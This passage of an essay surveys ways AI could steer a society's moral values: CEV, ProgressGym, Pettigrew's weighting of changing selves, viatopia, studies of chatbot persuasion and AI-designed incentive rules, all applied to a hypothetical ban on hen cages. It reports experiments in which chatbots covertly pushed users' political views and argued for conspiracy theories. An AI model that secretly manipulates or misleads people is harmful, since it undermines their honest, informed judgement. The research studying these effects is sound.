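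Agreement here depends on how strong and clear preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A weak and confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to need much less agreement to block something than to impose it. For example, if our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, the system shouldn't make anyone eat it, but it might stop people from destroying it all. In the same essay, he treats these rules as provisional, since humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace them.

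CEV is attractive mainly because it could correct errors that everyone shares, including the programmers. Yudkowsky asks which practices that are normal today might one day look the way slavery looks to us, and one candidate is keeping chimpanzees in cages. A list of moral principles written today would probably contain its writers' blind spots. CEV also gives rival groups less to fight over. Yudkowsky asks what advice we would give to terrorists who were programming such a system and sincerely feared making a moral mistake. Neither side would want the other to build in its own morality, but each might accept a system that extrapolated everyone's volition.

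Another stated aim is to "Keep humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny". The extrapolation gives some weight to people's present decisions. As people become wiser, their decisions should come closer to their volitions, until they could settle matters by direct vote. Where humanity's future depends on decisions people have not yet made, the system should leave the options open and wait. If people's extrapolated wishes were against having such a system, it should replace itself or shut down.

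Until people reach that stage, however, a prediction of what they would want can override what they say they want. Yudkowsky thinks it wrong for one human to treat another this way. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his answer should stand, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Machines might deserve more trust because they could extrapolate more reliably and would lack the human urge to meddle. But humans would build the machine and decide when it was reliable enough to switch on, so in practice a protesting public would have to trust those humans' judgment.

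The shifting-standard problem also arises within the extrapolation. To work out what people would want after growing up further together, the system has to simulate a society whose members influence one another. Some of that influence would be education and some manipulation, and the system must tell the two apart. Yudkowsky would extrapolate people as they would wish, so that their own view of how they should change settles the question. That helps if those views agree. Yudkowsky accepts that there could be several stable end points, each best by its own standard, and that the programmers' first choices might decide which one humanity reaches. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat CEV as a "privileged reward", an objective based on a moral judgement that one set of values is correct.

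LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* says the two main problems with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) are that it is difficult to implement and that human values may never converge. An early reply, *SIAI CV critique*, favors a continuing exchange between the AI and humanity over a collective volition worked out in advance. Yudkowsky's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents CEV as a goal only for developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated targets. No developer is close to being that confident today, so for now CEV is more useful for describing what a good goal might be than for finding one.

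### Continuing the direction of past moral change

The historical record of how people's values changed offers something more concrete to work with. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose in *ProgressGym* that AI systems learn how moral progress happened and help to continue it. They worry that systems trained on today's opinions will entrench today's blind spots.

The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, newspapers, legal documents and speeches. For each of nine centuries, they trained a small and a large version of the language model Llama 3 on that century's texts. These 18 models stand in for the people of their time. To compare values, the researchers gave a model 5,104 moral questions and condensed its answers into 19 scores, which cover, for example, how it ranks moral rules when they conflict.

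The researchers then test a system on three tasks, each of which moves through the centuries. In the first, the system has to keep up with each century's values as they change. In the second, it sees the values of past centuries and has to approximate those of later ones. In the third, influence runs both ways, because the system learns from the century's model and the researchers then train that model on the system's output, as if people had been taking its advice. They compare the result with what actually happened.

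Qiu and colleagues tested two approaches. One simply retrains the system on each new century's preferences. The other projects the trend in those preferences one or two centuries ahead and trains on the projection. They combined each approach with two common training methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first builds a model of what people prefer and then trains the system to please that model, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the preferences directly. On the task of anticipating later values, the better variant of each combination scored as follows, with higher scores meaning closer to the future:

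| Training method | Follow each century | Project one century ahead | Project two centuries ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 23.3 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| DPO | 31.7 | 31.3 | 30.1 |

Projection helped with RLHF, but the system with the highest score did not try to look ahead. In the task with mutual influence, projecting two centuries ahead did best, scoring 39.0, only slightly above the 38.6 for simple following with RLHF. Some runs damaged the model so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. Nearly all the texts are in English, and the models reproduce historical trends in values only to a limited degree.

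Better texts and models could fix those problems, but even a perfect score would not show that a system's values are right. The tasks that measure progress compare a system's values with those of later centuries and give later centuries more weight, so a system scores well if it matches what people came to believe, even if they were wrong. Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as strictly value-neutral because they make no assumption about the direction of progress, but they do assume that progress runs forward in time.

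History gives plenty of reason to doubt that. The Atlantic slave trade grew for most of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, so an observer in 1750 who took the direction of change as a guide would have supported it. The cages in the animal program are a product of the twentieth century. Trends can also reverse. Qiu and colleagues found that religion in their texts peaked in the sixteenth century and fell sharply after the seventeenth. Someone extrapolating in 1550 would have expected it to keep rising. If the models' answers reflect the later fall, the test would give that person a lower score on morals as well as on forecasting, whether or not the decline of religion was a moral gain.

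A defender could borrow Sauer's view that the process by which societies keep or drop norms is biased towards improvement. If that is right, the direction of change is some evidence of what is better. The strength of that evidence depends on what caused the change. A shift in opinion caused by learning how much pain hens can feel deserves more weight than one caused by a cage manufacturers' advertising campaign. A system could try to tell these apart by examining the reasons people gave at the time, but it would then be relying on its judgement of those reasons and hardly at all on the trend.

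Acting on the trend also spoils it as evidence. A system that predicts growing acceptance of cages and adjusts its advice to match helps make the prediction come true. Researchers using ProgressGym can detect this effect because they know how history went without the system. A country in the middle of a steering program has no record of how its opinions would have changed otherwise. A trend in moral opinion therefore shows, at best, what is likely to come next. It can support a claim about what is right only if there is some other reason to trust the process behind it.

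Kenward and Sinclair suggest a "minimal principle" that doesn't depend on dates. Under it, a change in values counts as progress if it substantially reduces the likelihood of catastrophic, large-scale suffering without a corresponding rise in human rights violations. The growth of the slave trade fails that test, however many people went along with it. The principle is deliberately incomplete, since there may be other kinds of progress, and many sets of values would satisfy it. It leaves open whether the suffering of hens counts, which the founders and heirs might disagree about.

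If people can agree on even a partial standard, machines might drive progress that humans fail to make. The environment is the obvious case. Most Europeans say they care about it as much as about other people, but their behaviour falls far short. People find it hard to see distant, unintended harm as a moral emergency. A machine with more demanding values could keep pointing to the harm and apply the standards that people profess but don't act on. Kenward and Sinclair acknowledge that others have made such arguments but don't find them convincing.

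Their first objection is political. The engineers would have to choose one set of progressive values out of many, and they have no mandate to choose for everyone else. Their second objection is that people often resent those who claim moral superiority and discount the views of outsiders, and a machine with advanced morals would be an outsider claiming moral superiority. Reformers have won people over by argument, example and self-sacrifice, but a machine can offer little besides argument.

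The psychological objection is weaker than it was. Kenward and Sinclair knew of no direct research on how people respond to machines with progressive morals, but in the 2026 experiments chatbots shifted people's moral judgements for at least two weeks. That result strengthens the political objection, because if engineers can change a population's morals, it matters more whether anyone gave them the right to. Kenward and Sinclair would rather have AI inform human decisions without computing moral values. For the animal program, that could mean a system that measures stress in caged hens and leaves the country to decide what to do about it.

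### Weighing the people before and after

Another approach gives both the founders and the heirs a say. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew developed it for individuals, starting from "nudges", which influence a choice by changing how the options appear without removing any. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the term, proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people nudged would judge themselves better off afterwards. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) considers nudges that change people's values. Someone who would rather stay childless might adopt after a government nudge, come to love the child and be grateful. The nudge passes Thaler and Sunstein's test, though it served an end the person didn't have at the time.

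The test can still fail if people are asked both before and after. In a case Pettigrew calls Unhappy Parent, a man slightly prefers becoming a parent to staying childless. If he is nudged into adopting, he will still prefer being a parent, but he will value his whole life far less than before. He would approve of the nudge both times even though it made him worse off.

Pettigrew's solution treats a person as a series of selves and has the present self choose on behalf of them all. Each self puts a value on the life it is actually part of, and the chooser takes a weighted average. In the table, the present self gets three quarters of the weight and the future self one quarter:

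| Case and choice | Value before | Value after | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent: stay childless | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Happy Parent: adopt | 8 | 128 | 38 |
| Unhappy Parent: stay childless | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Unhappy Parent: adopt | 128 | 12 | 99 |

The method explains why the unhappy parent shouldn't adopt. By the same method, the nudge in the happy parent's case is acceptable, though Pettigrew at first thought it illegitimate. Everyone affected gets some say, and planners have to state how much.

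Applied to a country, though, the method rewards the kind of influence that caused the trouble. Suppose the founders value keeping meat at 12 and banning it at 8, while heirs who grow up under a ban value the ban at 128. The ban wins as soon as the founders give the heirs more than one thirtieth of the weight, because 8 + 120/30 = 12. But the program itself produces the 128. Heirs brought up to adore a country full of cages could value that country just as highly, and a program that produces fanatics would score higher than one that produces people with mild opinions.

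Pettigrew allows a chooser to give no weight to a self whose values are morally abhorrent. For example, someone who now finds eating meat unacceptable can disregard the past self who valued it. This rule would let the planners disregard the fanatics, but only if they already knew which values were abhorrent. The heirs could use the same rule to disregard the founders.

A further problem arises if steering improves people's moral judgement. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Cheragh, who could write a novel that meets her present standards. Writing it would raise her standards, and she would then wish she had not written it. A good moral education might do something similar to a country. Later generations might have better moral judgement and a lower opinion of how they treat animals. Under Pettigrew's theory, their lower scores would count against the education.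 This is a reason not to use the theory to choose moral goals. It is not a mistake in the theory, which is about what is good for the person choosing.

The weights are also hard to find. A government can look at what people say and what they have chosen before, but many people have never decided how much their future selves should count, let alone future generations. Since a country's policies affect how many people will be born, the planners would also have to decide whether a larger generation should get more weight. Pettigrew sets aside the parallel problem for individuals.

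### Postponing the choice

If the founders can't justify a final goal, they could try to leave their heirs in a good position to choose one. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have argued for a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what the best society would be. MacAskill has since proposed a broader idea, "viatopia". Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as a halfway stage from which a society is likely to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. A long reflection would be one version of it.

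MacAskill compares humanity to people lost in the wilderness, who can sensibly climb to higher ground before they know where to go. Every generation has been confident about its ideal society, and later generations have found that ideal appalling. MacAskill therefore rejects blueprints for an ideal society, as Popper did, but thinks solving one urgent problem at a time won't be enough if AI far beyond human ability brings many huge problems at once. Someone will have to decide, for instance, whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time for thought.

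A provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It also includes keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and arranging public debate so that better arguments win over time. In the animal program, the founders might ban cages in a few regions, pay for research into what hens feel and teach children how to weigh an argument, but they would not train every chatbot in the country to oppose meat.

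CEV contains a similar instruction to wait. LessWrong's *coherent extrapolated volition* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that where extrapolated wishes diverge, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not try to decide. But under CEV a machine predicts where reflection would lead, whereas in a long reflection people do the reflecting, so nobody has to forecast moral ideas that don't exist yet. Any change in people's values also comes through their own reasoning, which matters if it is valuable for a people to decide its own future.

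Still, the conditions for a good choice are not neutral. A religious community that values obedience to scripture may see a program that encourages everyone to question their values as an attack on its way of life. Someone also has to judge which arguments are better, and the system that ranks them would have considerable influence over the outcome. MacAskill wants these arrangements to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, which rules out some futures to keep others possible.

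Waiting may not keep the choice open either. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that values, institutions and distributions of power can become locked in, though how permanent AI could make them is a separate question. If a country spends fifty years reflecting while its rivals compete, the rivals might make the choice for it. Delay also harms the hens outside the trial regions, which stay in their cages while the founders and heirs work out what they owe to hens. A government that postpones the final goal therefore still has to decide what to do about those hens now.

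## Changing moral and political views through conversation

While a government decides what to do about the hens, it can use a chatbot to discuss them with its citizens. Unlike a poster, a chatbot can answer each person's objections, and a popular one could raise the subject with millions of people when they ask for a recipe. Whether this would change a country depends on how much a conversation changes a person's views, how long the change lasts, and how often people have such conversations. Researchers have measured the size of the change many times, but they have rarely followed it for more than a month or two, and they have hardly ever measured how often such conversations happen.

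### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether AI models are more persuasive than elite debaters and professional canvassers. Participants in Britain rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Compared with that group, ordinary people recruited online shifted their partners' ratings by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters (four of them world champions) by 8.3, and the AI models by about 13.

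The debaters then spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still trailed the AI by 4 points. The AI normally wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage disappeared.

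Speed seems to matter because it lets the AI make more claims. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed ones about 12, and the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness between the groups of persuaders. *Just the Facts* (2026) similarly found that a chatbot discussing conspiracy theories was much less effective when it had to argue without evidence. Telling people in advance that it would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message.

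People respond to reasons, which is reassuring, but they also respond to false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people could barely tell which partners had made things up. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans, and found that arguing against the theories was not consistently more persuasive. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them far worse at promoting conspiracies. So a program could probably persuade people of false claims, such as that hens like cages, unless someone made its chatbots stick to the facts.

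Persuasion can also change what people do, at least immediately. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence, and the AI by 21 pence.

### How often the occasion arises

In all these experiments, people had agreed to discuss a topic that someone else had chosen. The communication researcher Felix Simon argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them.

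Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this in ordinary use. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered the experiment proper, which had three arms:

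| Arm | People | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | Eight weeks with a chatbot that secretly argued against their view |
| Control | 1,106 | Eight weeks with the ordinary chatbot |
| Open | 632 | Eight weeks with the ordinary chatbot, then one openly persuasive conversation |

The topic was universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions. The researchers chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits into conversations about jobs, money or automation. Under the covert instruction, the chatbot was to mention it briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted.

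Eight weeks of the covert campaign moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations towards the side the chatbot argued. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If a payment of $1,500 a month had been put to a vote, the covert campaign would have shifted the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point shift could easily be zero, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

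The covert chatbot seldom had a chance to argue. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert arm to encounter the topic of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then gave all three arms an economics story in the daily news digest and a set of suggested questions about money, which raised the share to 60%. Basic income still came up in only 3.4% of the covert arm's conversations. Other political topics would have offered even fewer openings, since questions about economic problems made up 1.8% of conversations on the platform and questions about abortion 0.04%. The animal program might do better because people often talk to chatbots about food, but someone who asks for an omelette recipe hasn't asked to discuss farming.

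Low reach explains only part of the difference. Being in the covert arm made people 51 percentage points more likely to hear the chatbot argue its side at least once. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on a person who was reached. Reaching everyone would therefore have doubled the effect, but only to a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. The covert messages were also much weaker, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences naming basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat. People whose earlier chats had suggested more openings for the argument later heard it more than twice as often as those with few, but their views shifted no more.

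I would not separate the two problems too sharply, though.

A covert persuader has to be brief because a long argument about basic income in the middle of a chat about holiday budgets would look odd. Even the brief mentions led people in the covert group to rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and made them slightly less willing to keep using it.

Velez and colleagues tested only one restrained instruction. A company could go further by training a model to be more persuasive or having it draw on slanted sources, though this would also be easier to detect. On the other hand, the topic was one on which people's views should be easy to change, and the participants were paid to chat at least ten times a week.

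An open campaign doesn't have to wait for a chance to raise its subject. A school can put a course on animals in the timetable, and a political campaign can contact voters first. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported in October 2026 that American campaigns were experimenting with AI that texts voters, sometimes to persuade them. Reaching people still costs money. Simon cites an estimate that, with this expense included, AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is useful but not transformative, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence so far that the persuasive power seen in studies has carried over to the real world.

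### Stricter and more lenient moral judgements

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by Yue Teng and colleagues, reports an experiment on moral judgements. Fifty-three young people in Hong Kong rated eight scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After each rating, the participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four cases they discussed the scenario, and in the other four they discussed something harmless, such as cats and dogs. They then rated the scenario again, and 47 of them rated the scenarios a third time two weeks later.

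The chatbot argued for strictness with people who had given low ratings, and their average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, then was 4.7 after two weeks. Among people who had given high ratings, it argued for leniency, and the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, then to 6.8. The amount of punishment people wanted did not reliably change with their ratings. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the harmless one, which the researchers take as a sign that participants hadn't noticed the influence.

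The weakness is in how the chatbot chose which way to push each rating. It pushed every rating above 5 down and every rating below 5 up, so it always pushed towards the middle of the scale. Ratings tend to move that way without any persuasion, an effect called regression to the mean. Someone who gives the teacher an 8 may usually think the case deserves a 7 but be in a severe mood that day. If asked again later, they will probably give a lower rating, even without talking to a chatbot.

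Teng and colleagues answer this by splitting the control scenarios at 5 in the same way. Over the five minutes, the ratings the chatbot had argued about changed significantly, but neither the high nor the low control ratings did. This is a good answer for the immediate effect, but it works less well for the following two weeks, when the high control ratings fell significantly and the ratings the chatbot had already lowered held steady. The researchers interpret this steadiness as lasting persuasion. But the control ratings were falling towards the level the chatbot had argued for, which closed part of the gap between the two sets of ratings. Some people would probably have become more lenient by then without the chatbot. Measuring the lasting effect would require comparing the whole change over two weeks in both groups, but this test compares only the last two ratings.

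The harmless chats also don't rule out that five minutes of thinking about the teacher might soften a harsh judgement, even if the chatbot took no side. A larger experiment could settle both points by randomly choosing which side the chatbot argues. It would also show whether a chatbot can push people away from the middle, which a program to make a country much stricter about cages would need to do.

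### How long the change lasts

Velez and colleagues avoided the midpoint problem in a side experiment, run before the main one, by randomly assigning people to one of two versions of a chatbot. One version argued that social media is good for mental health, and the other gave a balanced account. The researchers paid 4,423 people to discuss the subject with their assigned version for about a week in July 2026, so reach was not a problem. The favourable version moved views by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and after nine weeks it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

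Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer, going back in September 2026 to 2,782 of their participants, most of whom had held their conversations ten months earlier. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. People who had taken part in the donation experiment received a new £1 four and a half months later. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

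Gains in intellectual humility may last longer. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether AI conversations can make people more aware that they might be wrong. The study had 400 participants, and after two weeks the treated group still had its full advantage over the control group. A lasting effect would suit planners who want to teach citizens to weigh arguments rather than to oppose meat, though two weeks is early to judge whether it lasts.

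| Experiment | What changed | Time since the first measurement | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | All of it |
| Velez and colleagues | Views on social media | 3 weeks | 58% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Views on British politics | 1 month | 36–42% |
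| Velez and colleagues | Views on social media | 9 weeks | 16%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Views on British policies | 5–10 months | 14% |

The rows come from different topics and models, so they don't form a single curve, but views on politics and social media clearly fade.

Repeating the message doesn't necessarily stop its effect from fading. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) had 1,283 people play a five-round game in groups of about five. Each round, every player received 10 tokens and chose how many to contribute to flood defences. If the group contributed an average of at least 6 each, everyone kept their remaining tokens. Otherwise, there was an 80% chance that everyone lost all their tokens for that round. In every round, some players talked to an AI assistant that urged them to contribute more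 before they made their final decision. Contributions rose in the first round, but the effect soon faded.

Assistants that urged players to keep their tokens had a larger effect, and it lasted throughout the game. Groups without an assistant met the target in 3.75 of the five rounds on average, compared with about 4.2 for groups with a cooperative assistant and 2.0 for groups with a selfish assistant tailored to each player. This difference may not mean that selfishness is easier to teach, because the selfish assistants also asked for bigger changes. They typically suggested contributing two or three fewer tokens, while the cooperative ones suggested adding one. Players without an assistant already contributed 6.3 tokens on average, so the cooperative assistants had little room to raise contributions.

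### From one conversation to fifty years

Multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations in fifty years gives an impossible total. Sixty conversations, one every ten months, at 12.9 points each would add up to 774 points on a scale that ends at 100.

The sum goes wrong because it ignores fading. Suppose each conversation moves a person by e points, and a share r of any shift survives until the next conversation. Just after the nth conversation, the total shift is

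e × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

which can never exceed e / (1 − r). With e = 12.9 and r = 1/7, roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues found, the limit is about 15 points just after a conversation and about 2 points just before the next. Sixty conversations would achieve hardly more than two.

But this formula assumes that old shifts fade as quickly as new ones, and they may not. If people lost 60% of the remaining effect every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, but the AI's effect was still 1.9 points. If those 1.9 points never faded and every conversation added another 1.9, ten conversations over about eight years would leave a shift of 19 points. In a long program, the small effect that remains after a year therefore matters more than the larger one measured on the first day.

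Both calculations also assume that the tenth conversation works as well as the first. People might grow bored or irritated, or they might come to trust the chatbot more. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected four weekly conversations on one topic from each of 770 Italians, which is the right kind of data for studying repetition. However, everyone in the study talked to an AI, so it can't show how opinions would have changed without one. The weekly surveys by Velez and colleagues gave no clear sign that the effects of covert persuasion build up, but participants were exposed to very little of it.

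People who change their minds may also change other people's. If each convert wins over half a person on average, and those people do the same, the total is twice the number converted directly. If each wins over more than one, the view spreads without further help. Researchers who survey only the people who talked to the chatbot miss this spread. Costello and colleagues came closer to measuring it by asking participants to write mock social media posts. When the chatbot had argued against a conspiracy theory, the posts improved greatly. When it had argued for one, they changed little, even though it had changed beliefs in both cases. So a shift in people's opinions is a poor guide to what they will pass on.

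Opponents would talk to people too. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could reverse conspiracy beliefs that a chatbot had created. If farmers' associations ran their own chatbots, they might cancel out much of the animal program's effect, and the result would depend on who reached more people. In an experiment with 336 people, *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found signs that people with extreme views hold them more firmly when a chatbot disagrees, so a campaign could strengthen its opponents' resolve. A company that controlled most of the chatbots in a country would face less of this competition, since it could decide which positions its models argue for.

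Multiplication could also give too low a figure. In the earlier calculation of how a value spreads, winning over 2% of other people's learners in every round eventually raised support from 45% to 59%. A small effect can therefore matter a great deal if it changes what each generation passes on to the next. No experiment has measured this kind of change. To do so, researchers would have to give whole towns different chatbots for years, let opponents respond, and survey the users' neighbours and children.

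Planners may not need the change to last, however. A shift in opinion that fades within a few months lasts long enough to win a referendum to ban cages, and the ban would still be in force after most voters had returned to their old views.

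## Designing rules and incentives with AI

The planners can also act by setting rules, such as a ban on cages. Economists call the design of such rules mechanism design. In one classic example, the highest bidder in a sealed-bid auction pays only the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by lying about what the item is worth to them. Economists can solve simple cases like this on paper, but a tax system is too complicated, and people don't respond to rules the way they do in textbooks. Some researchers therefore let AI systems search for good rules by trial and error on simulated people.

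### A rule trained to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) asked how a group should divide wealth that its members create together. In each of ten rounds, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive equal amounts, between 2 and 10 coins each. Everyone decides how many coins to put into a common fund, which grows by 60% before a rule divides it among the players. If the rule divides it equally, a player gets back only 0.4 of a coin for each coin they put in, so each player earns more by keeping their coins, but the group as a whole earns less.

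The researchers began with about 4,000 records of people playing under various rules. They trained neural networks to imitate these people, and then gave the imitation players a way to vote. Earlier trials had shown that people's votes depend mostly on what a rule pays them relative to the coins they start with. An imitation player therefore prefers rule A to rule B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−1.4 × (A − B)))

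where A and B are the player's total payouts under each rule, divided by the coins the player receives per round. If a rule pays someone one round's coins more over the whole game, they vote for it about 80% of the time. An AI system then learned by trial and error to divide the fund so as to win as many of these votes as possible. Finally, new people played under the AI's rule and under a rival, and voted on which to play again for money. The researchers used the new data to improve the imitation players and repeated the process.

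The main rivals were three familiar ideas of fairness. Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins, and three poor players each put in both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the rivals divide it as follows. The last column gives the real vote, across all the starting endowments that the researchers tried:

| Rival rule | Basis for payouts | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets | Votes for the AI's rule over this one |
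|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | Share of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

The AI's rule was closest to the liberal egalitarian one. It allowed for unequal starting endowments, but it returned almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. Where the endowments were most unequal, it only tied with the liberal egalitarian rule.

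It mattered that the first system had trained on players that imitated real people. When the researchers trained a second system on perfectly self-interested players, it learned to pay mainly the three poor players. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, and 57.2% of people preferred the first system's rule. That rule also won 62.4% of the vote against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. The referees gave poor players too little credit for contributing generously.

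Koster and colleagues present this as a way to develop policies, and they reject the idea of "AI government". Voting doesn't settle what the goal should be, and in this game only the players' interests count. A planner trained on the votes of farmers and shoppers would help hens only as far as the voters cared about them.

### A rule trained to protect a shared resource

The common fund in the investment game starts afresh every round. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource*, studied a pool that carries over between rounds and can run out, like a fish stock. It starts at its maximum of 200 units. Each round, a planner gives units to four players, who keep some as earnings and return the others. Returned units grow by 40%, so players who return about 71% of what they receive can hold the pool steady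 and keep the rest every round.

Simple rules failed in opposite ways. When the planner gave everyone equal shares, people took advantage of one another, and only 5% of groups still had all four players active after 40 rounds. When it gave shares in proportion to what each player had last returned, anyone who returned nothing got nothing from then on. Under that rule, 60% of games lasted to the end, but never with all four players. An even mixture of the two rules kept all four players active in 30% of games.

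The researchers then trained an AI planner on imitation players to maximise the group's total earnings. With real people, 65% of its games lasted 40 rounds, more than half of them with all four players still active. Earnings were about 150% higher than under the proportional rule, the best of the simple ones, and more equal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same, was just over 0.2 instead of just under 0.4. These results come from 160 groups, 40 for each rule.

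The planner favoured people who returned a lot when the pool was low, and shared more equally as it filled. It usually cut off players who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then tempted them back with a generous offer. The researchers condensed this into a formula that they could explain to players:

player's share = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (player's last return / everyone's last return)

The fraction of the pool that is shared equally among all players is w = (R/200)²², where R is the size of the pool. When the pool is full, at 200 units, w is 1 and everyone gets the same amount. At 190 units w is about 0.32, and at 180 it is only 0.10. Equal sharing has to wait until the pool is nearly full, because otherwise returning players get too little to participate properly.

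Players earned about as much under the formula as under the AI planner, and their earnings were more equal. With a retrained planner, players later earned somewhat more than under the formula, again less equally, but players judged the formula fairer and said they would rather play under it again. The researchers had explained how the formula worked but had said only that the planner aimed to make everyone as much money as possible, so players may have liked the explanation as much as the rule. Either way, a government could use AI to find a rule and then pass a version that its citizens can read.

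### When the planner leaves

Neither experiment switched the planner off. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, did so with pairs of simple learning programs that repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. A planning program could add to their payoffs or subtract from them, and it chose payments by working out how each one would change what the learners did next. After 4,000 rounds it left, and the learners played 4,000 more. The researchers tried this with three games:

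| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff if both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Payoff for defecting against a cooperator | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Payoff for cooperating against a defector | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Payoff if both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mutual cooperation without a planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Mutual cooperation with the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Mutual cooperation after the planner had left | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

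In the Stag Hunt, a player whose partner cooperates gets 3 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Once both cooperate, neither has a reason to stop, so they needed the planner only to reach that point. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting pays one point more whatever the partner does, so cooperation collapsed. Chicken falls in between. Defecting pays slightly more against a cooperator, but cooperating pays more against a defector, so pairs tend to end up with one cooperator and one defector. Cooperation averaged 53.8%, but it varied widely between runs and might have fallen further with more time.

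The planner's spending was a poor guide to whether it was still needed. As cooperation spread in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner switched from rewarding cooperation to punishing defection. Its payments fell towards zero because defection had become rare, but the learners kept cooperating only because they would be fined for defecting. A government in the same position might see so few fines that it wrongly dismissed its inspectors.

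Whether a cage ban could safely expire therefore depends on the incentives egg farmers would face without it. If caged eggs are cheaper to produce and shops will always buy them, farmers face something like a Prisoner's Dilemma, and cages will return. If shops stop stocking caged eggs once most farms have converted, a farmer who goes back to cages will have no buyers. That is closer to a Stag Hunt, and planners who want to stop intervening one day should try to create those conditions.

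The near-total cooperation also required a planner that could calculate exactly what the learners' strategies were worth to them. A planner dealing with people would always have to estimate this. When this planner had to estimate it from the learners' play, mutual cooperation reached only 61.3% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 52.2% in Chicken, though still 96.0% in the Stag Hunt.

### Whether people keep the habit

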